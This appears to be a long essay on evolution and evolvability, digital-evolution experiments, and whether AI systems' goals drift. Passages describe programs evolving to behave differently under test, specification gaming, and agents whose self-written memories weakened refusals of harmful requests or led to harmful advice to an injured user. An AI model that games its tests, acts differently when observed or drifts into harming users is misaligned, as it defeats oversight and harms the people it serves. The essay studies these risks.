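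Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, tested whether a single rare mutation could explain how the bacteria evolved to use citrate. They revived samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. A few evolved to use citrate, all from generation 20,000 or later. If one rare mutation had been enough, the ancestor should have been as likely to evolve this ability as its descendants, so earlier mutations must have made it more likely to evolve.

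Quandt and colleagues (2015) traced part of this preparation to a mutation in the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase. Selection had favoured the mutation because it helped the bacteria grow on acetate, one of their own waste products. The first citrate users were very inefficient, and the mutation also happened to help them avoid dying out before further mutations improved them. Once they used citrate well, the same mutation became harmful, and new mutations reversed its effect.

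The long wait also depended on the bacteria's environment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) gave *E. coli* citrate and little or no other food, and bacteria that could use it appeared in as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrives every day, so a bacterium that uses citrate poorly benefits mainly after the glucose runs out and before more arrives. Similarly, an AI assistant that has gone 30,000 jobs in testing without a certain bad habit might acquire it quickly under customers who reward that habit more strongly.

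### Changes in evolvability

The tendencies that steer evolution can themselves evolve. Braendle, Baer and Félix (2010), in *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, studied the cells that form the egg-laying opening in two species of tiny worm. They used lines derived from four wild strains, which they had allowed to accumulate mutations for about 250 generations with very little selection. Some abnormal arrangements of the cells were common, while others appeared very rarely or never. But the strains differed in which abnormalities they tended to produce, and one species lost precision about twice as fast as the other. The changes that arise easily in one strain would therefore be a poor guide to those that arise easily in another, even though the two build the organ in almost the same way.

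Mutation rates can also rise when DNA repair fails, as it did in several of Lenski's populations. Wiser and colleagues found that these populations gained fitness faster. Failed repair raises the rate of harmful mutations as well as helpful ones.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) spent three years making lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly between producing cellulose and not producing it. Each switch required a new mutation. The researchers replaced lineages that failed to switch with copies of lineages that had succeeded. Selection therefore favoured lineages that were good at producing the next mutation, as well as those with the right form at the time.

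In the most successful lineages, one small stretch of DNA eventually mutated up to 10,000 times as often as it had originally. It contained a short sequence repeated several times. The machinery that copies DNA easily slips on such repeats and adds or drops a copy, which can switch a gene off or on again. The mutations were still random, but they now occurred mostly where they were likely to be useful.

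The bacteria evolved to switch quickly between two forms they could already reach. This shows that selection can make a slow change fast, but not that it can make a previously impossible form possible. The experiment also needed a special setup in which whole lineages died and others replaced them. A single AI assistant faces nothing like this, though a company that repeatedly discarded the assistants slowest to adapt to new policies might end up selecting for adaptability.

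### New designs for nervous systems

Some evolutionary changes seem to have allowed abilities that earlier designs could not support. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that this happened at least five times in the history of nervous systems. They focus on computational architecture, meaning the basic operations and memory available to a nervous system and the routes information takes through it.

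| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Locally, through a diffuse net of nerves | Coordinating a body of many cells, simple learning |
| Centralised | Flatworm | From the senses through a brain to the body | Combining several senses, learning that depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insect | Through loops that return results to earlier stages | Working memory, linking events separated in time |
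| Laminated | Bird | Through many interacting loops in parallel | Working on the same information in several ways at once |
| Reflective | Human being | As in the laminated type, but the brain can change the routes | Reorganising its own processing to suit a task |

The change from a centralised to a recurrent architecture added loops to the brain. Without them, information passes through once on its way from the senses to the muscles and is gone by the time the next event arrives. In a loop, activity can keep circulating, so the animal can connect a smell with a reward that comes a little later. A loop can also carry a copy of a movement command back to the senses, which lets an insect discount the apparent motion of the world when it turns its head.

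Natural selection can't favor a design for abilities that only distant descendants will have. Barron and colleagues therefore argue that each new architecture first spread because it made existing tasks more efficient or more reliable, and that the new abilities followed later. For example, a net of nerves coordinates a large body faster than drifting chemicals can. Much of the cellular machinery is older than nervous systems, including the channels that carry electrical signals in nerve cells. Evolution mainly changed how the parts were connected.

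The evidence comes from comparisons of living animals, which can't show that a centralised brain could never have acquired working memory in some other way. The boundaries between architectures are also blurred. Information in the nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans* flows mostly in one direction, but some connections loop back. It is therefore still uncertain whether an architecture rules out an ability or only makes it hard to evolve.

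A chain of thought gives a transformer this kind of loop without changing the network. An AI system with a fixed architecture may therefore gain some of what insects gained from a new architecture, as long as it can write something down and read it later.

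## Experiments with evolving programs and circuits

When programs evolve inside a computer, researchers can record every mutation and rerun the history as often as they like. This lets them test whether evolution would take the same path twice, which comparisons of living animals can't show. They also know exactly which parts of the system are fixed, because they wrote them.

Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves, with errors. The computer runs each program in a population for a short time in turn. Memory is limited, so programs that copy themselves quickly crowd out slower ones. The instruction set and the virtual machine, a simulated processor that carries out the instructions, stay fixed.

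### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, an early system of this kind. Its language has 32 instructions. Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to remove programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Programs could read and run each other's code but not overwrite it.

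*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that complex relationships between programs evolved the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened.

A single mutation can produce the first parasites in Tierra. Its programs locate code by searching for short patterns instead of using numbered addresses. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation turns 1100 into 1110, the program calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without a copying routine. Such an offspring can't reproduce alone, but its search for the missing routine may find a neighbour's, which it can run to copy itself. It competes well because it has only 45 instructions to copy instead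 of 80.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra executed. Resistant programs evolved, followed by parasites that could get around the resistance. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that used their copying routine and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and then cheats that exploited the groups evolved.

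Ray designed none of these relationships, but the parasites depended on his rules letting programs run each other's code. If the rules had forbidden this, as they forbade overwriting a neighbour, this kind of parasitism would have been impossible. The ancestor only reproduced, and its descendants did the same by new means, so this was not goal drift in any clear sense.

Ray ran his evolving programs on a virtual machine instead of using real machine code, partly because they might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. He also doubted that real machine code would support much evolution, since almost any mutation breaks a program, so he designed a language in which more mutants would work.

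### A complex function in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system, Avida, in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, programs in Avida can earn extra processor time by performing calculations that researchers choose to reward. Richard Lenski, who began the long-running *E. coli* experiment, used Avida with Ofria and others to study how complex abilities evolve.

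In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do no logic. The hardest function they rewarded was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Only one of the language's 26 instructions, "nand", is a logical operation. A program must use nand at least five times to perform EQU, and the shortest such program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

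EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that were also rewarded for eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, and it never evolved, although these populations went through more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The same programs were possible in both cases, but the simpler rewards made EQU far more likely by preserving pieces that could later form part of it.

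EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations without those rewards, but it may still have been possible. If each population had a 6% chance of evolving it, all 50 would fail about one time in twenty. No particular simpler function was necessary, however. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Withholding the reward for one simpler function would therefore have been an unreliable way to prevent EQU, because evolution could usually use others.

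Avida's complete records let Lenski and colleagues trace one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th change. The change just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. An inspector who assumed that every step towards a new ability must be an improvement would have dismissed this line just before EQU appeared.

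### How researchers measure the plateau

The researchers chose EQU as a target, and a population that reaches every rewarded target may have little left to evolve. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observes that most digital evolution soon stops producing anything qualitatively new.

To test for such a plateau, researchers need to distinguish useful novelty from random change. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, do this with evolutionary activity statistics. They first choose what to count, such as genotypes, and call each one a component. Every component i has a counter a<sub>i</sub>(t), which goes up by one for each time step that the component exists. If D(t) components exist at time t, their mean activity is

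Ā(t) = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>(t) / D(t)

A component may also survive by luck, so the researchers run a "shadow" population with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but choose at random which members reproduce and die. A component counts as a useful novelty once its counter reaches a level seldom seen in the shadow population. By this test, evolution is unbounded if such novelties keep arriving and the total of all the counters keeps growing.

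| System | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil record | Families of organisms | Unbounded |
| Echo | Agents that fight, trade and mate | Bounded |
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Not unbounded |
| Geb | Creatures controlled by neural networks | Unbounded, but disputed by its own author |

The result for Tierra comes from *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*. The comparison with life is not entirely even, because Bedau and colleagues had no shadow for the fossil record and assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted.

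In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models to pass the test and called their success "underwhelming", which suggested that the test was too easy. *Passing the ALife test*, by Channon, disputes that they passed, because one produced less new activity than its shadow population and another had lower mean activity. Channon reports that Geb did pass, in typical runs, but cautions that this may not mean much. Suppose a system holds at most 50 components and one of them survives forever. After t steps the mean activity is at least t/50, so it grows without limit even if the other 49 never last long. When Channon used the median instead and compared it with the shadow population, Geb's activity seemed to level off. But the shadow population also becomes less like the real one over time, so Channon trusts neither result.

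No finite run can show that novelty will continue forever, but experiments can measure how much more novelty a larger system produces. Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of Geb's most complex creatures grows with the logarithm of the size of the world and the limit on neurons, when both increase together. Each doubling of the system therefore adds about the same amount of complexity, and ten such increases require a system 1,024 times as large. Packard and colleagues also note that the statistics can count only kinds of entity that someone specified in advance, so they could miss a new kind.

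Taylor proposes five requirements for open-ended evolution and claims that together they are sufficient:

- Individuals must survive long enough to reproduce. Tierra and Avida ensure this by protecting each program from overwriting, which also limits how programs can affect one another.
- The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions. Avida's programs can evolve new calculations, but many of the great changes in life were new ways of sensing and acting.
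- Parents must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves. Tierra's programs can, though the machinery that interprets their code can't evolve.
- Mutations must often lead from one workable organism to another, or evolution gets stuck.
- Something must keep driving change, such as rivals that are evolving too.

Researchers have tried to supply more of that drive in Avida by adding parasites. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, parasites take part of a host's processor time if they can perform one of the functions the host uses to collect resources, so a host's best function can become a weakness. But none of the five requirements on the list depends on changing the basic rules, and life has met them all under fixed physical laws, so fixed rules alone can't explain the plateau. A more likely cause is that simulated worlds aren't rich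 enough.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with an ancestor that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with random code in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a memory with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a simple language called BFF, where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In every round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves. It did not score or reward any program.

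In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so the self-copiers rarely came from the initial random code. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that most self-copiers arose because programs modified themselves and one another.

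A later study by some of the same researchers, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), changed that account by testing each program directly. The earlier work could detect a self-copier only after it had spread. The researchers had to test about 5 million interacting programs to find one self-copier, compared with about 29 million uniformly random programs. When they instead drew half the bytes from the instructions, the number fell to 450,000. It fell further, to 94,000, when they included the value 64 in the set used for that half, because this value helps a program line up its copy with the start of the neighbouring program. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find self-copiers, though self-copiers still needed it to spread. John Koza had already found self-copiers by random search, using programs in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational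 Universality* (2025).

The fixed language made a large difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can express any computation. No self-copier arose, even after billions of executions. When the researchers planted one, its descendants often took over, so self-copiers can work in SUBLEQ but are extremely unlikely to arise from a random start. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the chance of a random string matching would be about one in 10<sup>60</sup>, although other working programs may exist.

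On a simulated Z80, a real processor design, early self-copying programs copied themselves a little at a time, and programs that used a more powerful copying instruction later replaced them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter that runs BFF programs stays fixed. A fixed substrate therefore did not prevent reproduction from starting on its own. It is still unknown how much complexity would follow, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence of later complexity anecdotal.

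### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Unlike a simulated world, which contains only what its programmers put into it, a real chip has properties that its users may never have considered. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with internal connections that software can rearrange.

Thompson evolved circuits to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, selecting them by how well they did it. After 5,000 generations, one did it perfectly. He then disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, and the circuit got worse. Evolution had favoured some subtle electromagnetic influence between parts that looked separate. The circuit also relied on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at temperatures like those in the laboratory.

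The fitness measure was performance on one chip in one room. An engineer would normally also want a circuit that works on other chips and on a hot day, but the measure did not reward that. The circuit did the task that Thompson had set, so this was not goal drift. Still, the result shows that a fixed substrate can allow more than its designers' description of it suggests. An inspector relying on a diagram of the connections would have ignored parts that the circuit needed.

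### When the score and the goal differ

Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which a population scored well without doing what the researchers wanted.

| What the researchers measured | What they wanted | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Creatures that walk or crawl | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| How high a creature's lowest block rose | Creatures that jump | Top-heavy poles that somersaulted |
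| Whether a program's output was in order | A repaired sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list |
| How closely output matched stored answers | A program that gave the right answers | A program that deleted the stored answers |
| Whether a network ate food and avoided poison | Networks that learn which objects are safe | Networks that ate every other object |

The last result was possible because the researchers had always alternated food and poison. Deleting the stored answers worked because the scoring program gave full marks when it could not find them, and every other program in the population then got full marks too.

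Researchers often fixed such problems by changing the measure, but this didn't always work. William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The next results violated another physical law, and the physicists gave up.

Removing an ability didn't always work either. In one experiment, researchers disabled the control that opened a robot's gripper, expecting the arm only to push a box around. The search found movements that struck the box against the gripper hard enough to force it open, and the robot picked up the box.

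The case most relevant to testing AI systems is an experiment by Ofria, who wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations while preventing them from reproducing faster. After every mutation, he paused the main population and measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment. If it reproduced faster than its parent, he deleted it. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

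The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. Some programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to reproduce, and then reproduced quickly in the main population. Ofria wanted reproduction speed to stay constant outside the test, but he had measured it in the test, and programs could detect the difference.

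Ofria next gave the test random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the calculations that sped them up. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

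None of these programs needed to understand that it was being tested. Ofria deleted the mutants that were fast in the test, so the survivors included the few that were slow only in the test. A company could get a similar result if it tested new versions of its refund assistant on one fixed set of complaints, discarded the versions that were too generous, and made more copies of the remaining versions that customers rated best.

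It is hard to say how common such episodes are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. They checked the stories with the people involved, so the collection is good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, but it doesn't record how many experiments went as planned. Its contributors think, from experience rather than a count, that a mismatch between measure and goal is probably the most common surprise in their field.

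The collection also includes experiments in which researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates. Mutation sometimes stopped altogether, because most mutations are harmful in the short run, and the populations could then no longer adapt.

In Aevol, another system for digital evolution, organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. Researchers first set a small fitness penalty for producing it, and organisms evolved to release it. When the researchers increased the penalty, most populations soon stopped, but some kept releasing it, even when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. In many of the populations that continued, the genes for the substance overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so a mutation that stopped its release would usually have damaged a vital function too. Aevol's fixed rules allowed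 such overlaps but did not require them, so the protection depended on how each population's genes had happened to evolve.

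## Human values and strategies on a nearly unchanged brain

Human history is a useful natural experiment because people have changed how they live enormously while their brains have changed little. But it has happened only once, whereas Lenski and colleagues could run Avida fifty times and count how often EQU evolved.

### How little the brain has changed

In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer and colleagues (2018) used scans of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls to study the imprints that brains leave on the inside of the skull. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape reached today's range later, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The interval is wide partly because of a gap in the fossils. According to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), the sample included four skulls from 120,000 to 115,000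 years ago and then none until 36,000 years ago. The imprints show only a brain's size and outline, so its wiring could have changed without leaving a trace.

Human genes have kept changing since then. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and parts of the Middle East over more than 10,000 years. It found 479 gene variants that selection had strongly favoured or opposed, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. Some combinations of variants that now predict schizophrenia or scores on cognitive tests also changed in frequency. But those predictions come from industrial societies, and nobody knows what the same variants did for early farmers. People's innate drives may therefore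 differ somewhat from those of their ancestors, though the human brain has not gained a new architecture of the kind that separates insects from flatworms.

### Births and newborns

Some changes in behaviour, such as the worldwide fall in birth rates over about two generations, are much too fast for genes to explain. Women had about 5.3 children each in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024.

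These figures are total fertility rates, which Our World in Data (2026) defines as the average number of live births women would have if they lived through their childbearing years at the birth rates of a single period. The rate measures births, not how many children people want, so better contraception can lower it without any change in what people want. The rate also falls for a while if women postpone having children, even if they eventually have just as many.

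A population in a rich country needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The worldwide figure is nearer 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), estimate that humanity is probably already below replacement, while the UN's central projection puts this two decades away. They studied 236 countries and found that 219 had their own downward trends, none of which was levelling off. None of the usual explanations fits the pattern, so they suggest that modern life in general "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap".

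The treatment of newborns has varied even more. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) quotes figures from a book on the anthropology of childhood. Ache foragers in Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Many other societies treat the same act as murder. These figures compare different societies rather than one society over time, and they cover what parents did, often under great hardship, rather than what they thought was right.

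### The argument from contraception

Some writers on AI safety use this history to argue that a learning system may not pursue what its training rewarded. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* attributes versions of the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, the number of gene copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. This selection produced human brains, but people mostly want things like food, sex, company and respect, and hardly anyone wants to maximise copies of their genes. For most of human history, people who satisfied these wants had enough children to spread their genes, but contraception then let people have sex without having children. Similarly, a neural network may learn to pursue something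 that only accompanied a high score in training. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run right instead of going for the coin.

Yudkowsky also stresses, in a passage that Sotala quotes, that the link between human wants and fitness broke long after farming began, when many new technologies arrived too quickly for selection to respond. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about what a system will do once it becomes much more capable.

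The people who adopted contraception had never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they had not drifted from it. A child born 40,000 years ago and brought up today would presumably use contraception too. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's goal never changed.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala replies that evolution never selected for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths breeds all the pale ones, three quarters of the medium ones and half of the dark ones. In Sotala's example, the gene variant for pale wings then leaves 45 copies for every copy in the parents, and the variant for dark wings leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder is selecting for colour, not fitness. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark peppered moths became more common in England when soot blackened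 the cities, and pale ones took over again when the pollution cleared.

Sotala also argues that people still want the things selection favoured. A desire for sex was never enough, because a neglected baby dies, so people also needed to want children and care for them. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, tend to have large ones. People have therefore always weighed children against other things, and contraception gives them another way to act on their choice. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, which means the other 78% either had children or wanted them. An AI trained towards one constant target might keep to it more reliably than people, whose ancestors faced selection for many competing desires.

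One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the comparison with a breeder is misleading. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, the favoured colour depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target. The reader also pointed to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. A tactic that worked early in its training might fail later against better opponents, but the program was still learning to win. The reader agreed that human desires are old, but argued that they now have different consequences and that the argument from contraception depends only on this change.

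Sotala accepted much of this, and agreed with the weaker claim that a behaviour can stop serving its original purpose when circumstances change. Sotala rejected the stronger claim that history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal almost beyond recognition, because most people still want children, and because birth rates have been falling for only a short time and might stop falling. The finding that no country's downward trend is levelling off weakens the second reason. Even the weaker claim shows that the results of a system's drives can change while the drives stay constant.

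### How genes influence what people want

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes can shape people's values only indirectly. Turner points out that a child has to learn the concept of death, and that it probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable routes. For example, a simple innate circuit might detect cute faces and trigger a feeling of reward.

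One objection is that most people's brains might form the same concepts in roughly the same places. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. An innate circuit that detected the concept of a person in the usual place would fail in them, so it can't explain why they care about others. Turner puts the chance that genes directly detect several such mental events at about 3%, and concludes that genes mainly supply a rough architecture, learning rules and simple rewards.

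Learning can affect even basic perception. A comment on Turner's essay quotes a review of research from the 1960s on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Among 16 societies, American undergraduates were the most susceptible, judging the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings may help cause the illusion.

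Other commenters think genes have more control than Turner allows. One argues that animals had brain systems for seeking food and avoiding danger before they had anything like a human cortex. When newer parts of the brain evolved, they learned to predict signals from these older systems, such as hunger and fear. Genes therefore did not need to find the concept of a dangerous stranger, because anyone who learns the concept also learns to associate it with fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed these older systems more, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

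Another commenter described how a crude innate detector can guide the learning of something more precise. A newly hatched chick follows a large moving object nearby, normally its mother, and learns to recognise her in detail. In unusual surroundings, it may become attached to a person instead. Turner replied that the chick's learning still starts from something it can see, so the example doesn't show that genes can find an abstract concept.

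Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its lessons about AI safety, divides it into a part that learns and a part that steers. A commenter on Turner's essay explains that the steering part contains innate reward circuits that respond to plans as well as events. If someone imagines a plan that seems likely to lead to sex, these circuits reward the thought and encourage similar ones. They therefore keep influencing what a person learns throughout life. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes guesses that describing the reward circuits might take thousands of lines of informal computer code, but describing everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions.

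If Byrnes is right, a small fixed part of the brain can keep pulling a much larger learned part in certain directions. This makes some ways of life rare but not impossible. People have starved themselves for a cause, and monks and nuns have given up having children. A frozen language model may have less to keep it from drifting, because the process that rewarded it in training no longer runs.

### Does AI training share the same causes?

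In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that humans came to ignore genetic fitness for reasons that AI developers can avoid. Evolution changes genes slightly once per generation, while each brain learns constantly. A brain that updates itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Evolution doesn't correct a brain that is learning the wrong thing, and in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies.

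Human culture preserves some of that learning. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Unlike evolution, AI developers adjust the network itself and can correct it as it learns. Pope thinks they would have to be very foolish to recreate evolution's arrangement, in which a slow process contains a powerful learner but never supervises it.

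Pope also denies that modern people are ancient people moved to a new environment. Every baby starts learning afresh, so foragers and city dwellers are like two networks trained on different data. The differences between them therefore can't show how far one trained system will change when its environment changes.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the human case still counts as evidence. If people in every era had deliberately tried to maximise their genetic fitness, this would have been somewhat reassuring about AI, so it should be somewhat worrying that they did not. The response also points out that fitness limits culture, because groups that have few children tend to stay small. This check worked better when culture changed slowly. If human values depend heavily on upbringing, an AI's values may depend as heavily on its training data, which developers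 change with every new model.

Jan Kulveit argues in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading. Animals also pass on some of what they learn, so humans differ less sharply from other species than Pope suggests. This complicates Pope's explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly, but it doesn't show that AI training works like evolution.

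Pope thinks current models get their values mainly from their training data, and that the choice of architecture has little effect on them. If so, a developer could keep the same architecture and still produce very different values, so a fixed architecture would not prevent drift. Pope considers it riskier for AIs to keep refining their own training data than to help with other research, because the feedback could lead them away from human values, but expects developers to be able to manage this.

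### Why human culture keeps producing new things

Animal cultures can also accumulate changes. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus when she leaves to found a colony, and over millions of years these fungi have become genetically different from wild ones. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex. These examples come from *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024), which describes work by the anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman.

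Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents affect their offspring without changing their genes. They concluded that accumulation is not unique to people. Changes in the other systems build up for a while and then stop, whereas human culture seems able to continue indefinitely. They suggest this is because people can plan long sequences of steps, with smaller goals inside larger ones. Morgan's example is making breakfast, which involves fetching the pots, then measuring and cooking the ingredients, each of which has its own steps.

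Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, emphasizes the physical world more. People can improve a tool that relies on a familiar effect, or they can learn to use an effect that no earlier tool relied on. Derex argues that the second kind of change is what keeps culture open-ended. This agrees with Taylor's view that new kinds of behaviour draw on possibilities that already existed in physics and chemistry.

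On either explanation, a nearly fixed brain can keep producing new strategies, though these can serve very old desires. Hunger may lead one person to track an antelope and another to order dinner by phone.

### When a new strategy becomes a new value

Hunger, the desire for status, attachment to particular people and care for children recur across cultures, as one would expect if innate circuits keep steering what people learn. But shared circumstances could also explain this, since everyone needs food, babies are helpless everywhere, and anyone who lives in a group depends on what others think of them. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare humans with a second species that had human-like culture but different innate drives, and there isn't one. The historical record does show that people's strategies have varied far more than their basic drives.

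Whether people's values have also changed depends on how finely one describes them. An Ache parent and a parent in modern London both care about children and weigh them against other needs, so in that broad sense they have the same values. On a narrower value, such as whether anyone may kill a healthy newborn, their societies differ. Sotala prefers the broad description, and says even computer games appeal to old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence.

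Such broad descriptions rule out very little. People who kept slaves and people who campaigned to free them had the same basic drives. Similarly, the refund assistant could keep the broad goal of pleasing customers but go from tracing their parcels to paying anyone who complained, which is no longer what the company meant it to do.

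## AI agents whose weights do not change

The refund assistant's notes are one part of its context, which is all the text a model receives before it answers. An agent's context can also include the output of programs it has run and messages from other agents. Much of this text comes from the agent's earlier actions, so an agent can gradually change its own context. In theory, the right prompt could make some frozen networks compute anything, but only experiments can show what real agents do with the contexts they build.

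### Memory, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues tested four ways an agent can change itself. Three of them, through its memory, tools and workflow, do not change the model's weights.

In one memory test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds trying to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark and wrote down strategies based on its attempts. Researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without these strategies in its context. With them, it refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% without them, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded. A comparison with unrelated notes of the same length would be needed to tell whether the strategies' content or just the extra text weakened the refusals.

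A second test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the researchers wrote a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, then gave the agent a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured reassuring answers, and when a user said they had been shot, the agent told them to breathe deeply. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without a history, but when they were given one, they acted against the interests of the user or the business in most cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. The test measures how easily a misleading history sways an agent, but it can't show how often such histories arise, because the researchers wrote them.

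In one experiment, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and received ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until it suddenly became much worse at conversation 60. The logs showed that shortly before this, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A single event can therefore be enough to make an agent's behaviour worse, and a company that checked this agent after 50 conversations would have found nothing wrong.

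Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and the agent could write a small program for it and save it. The second was riskier, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the saved program had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound program carelessly. This is weaker evidence of drift, because an agent might make the same mistakes with a program it had just written.

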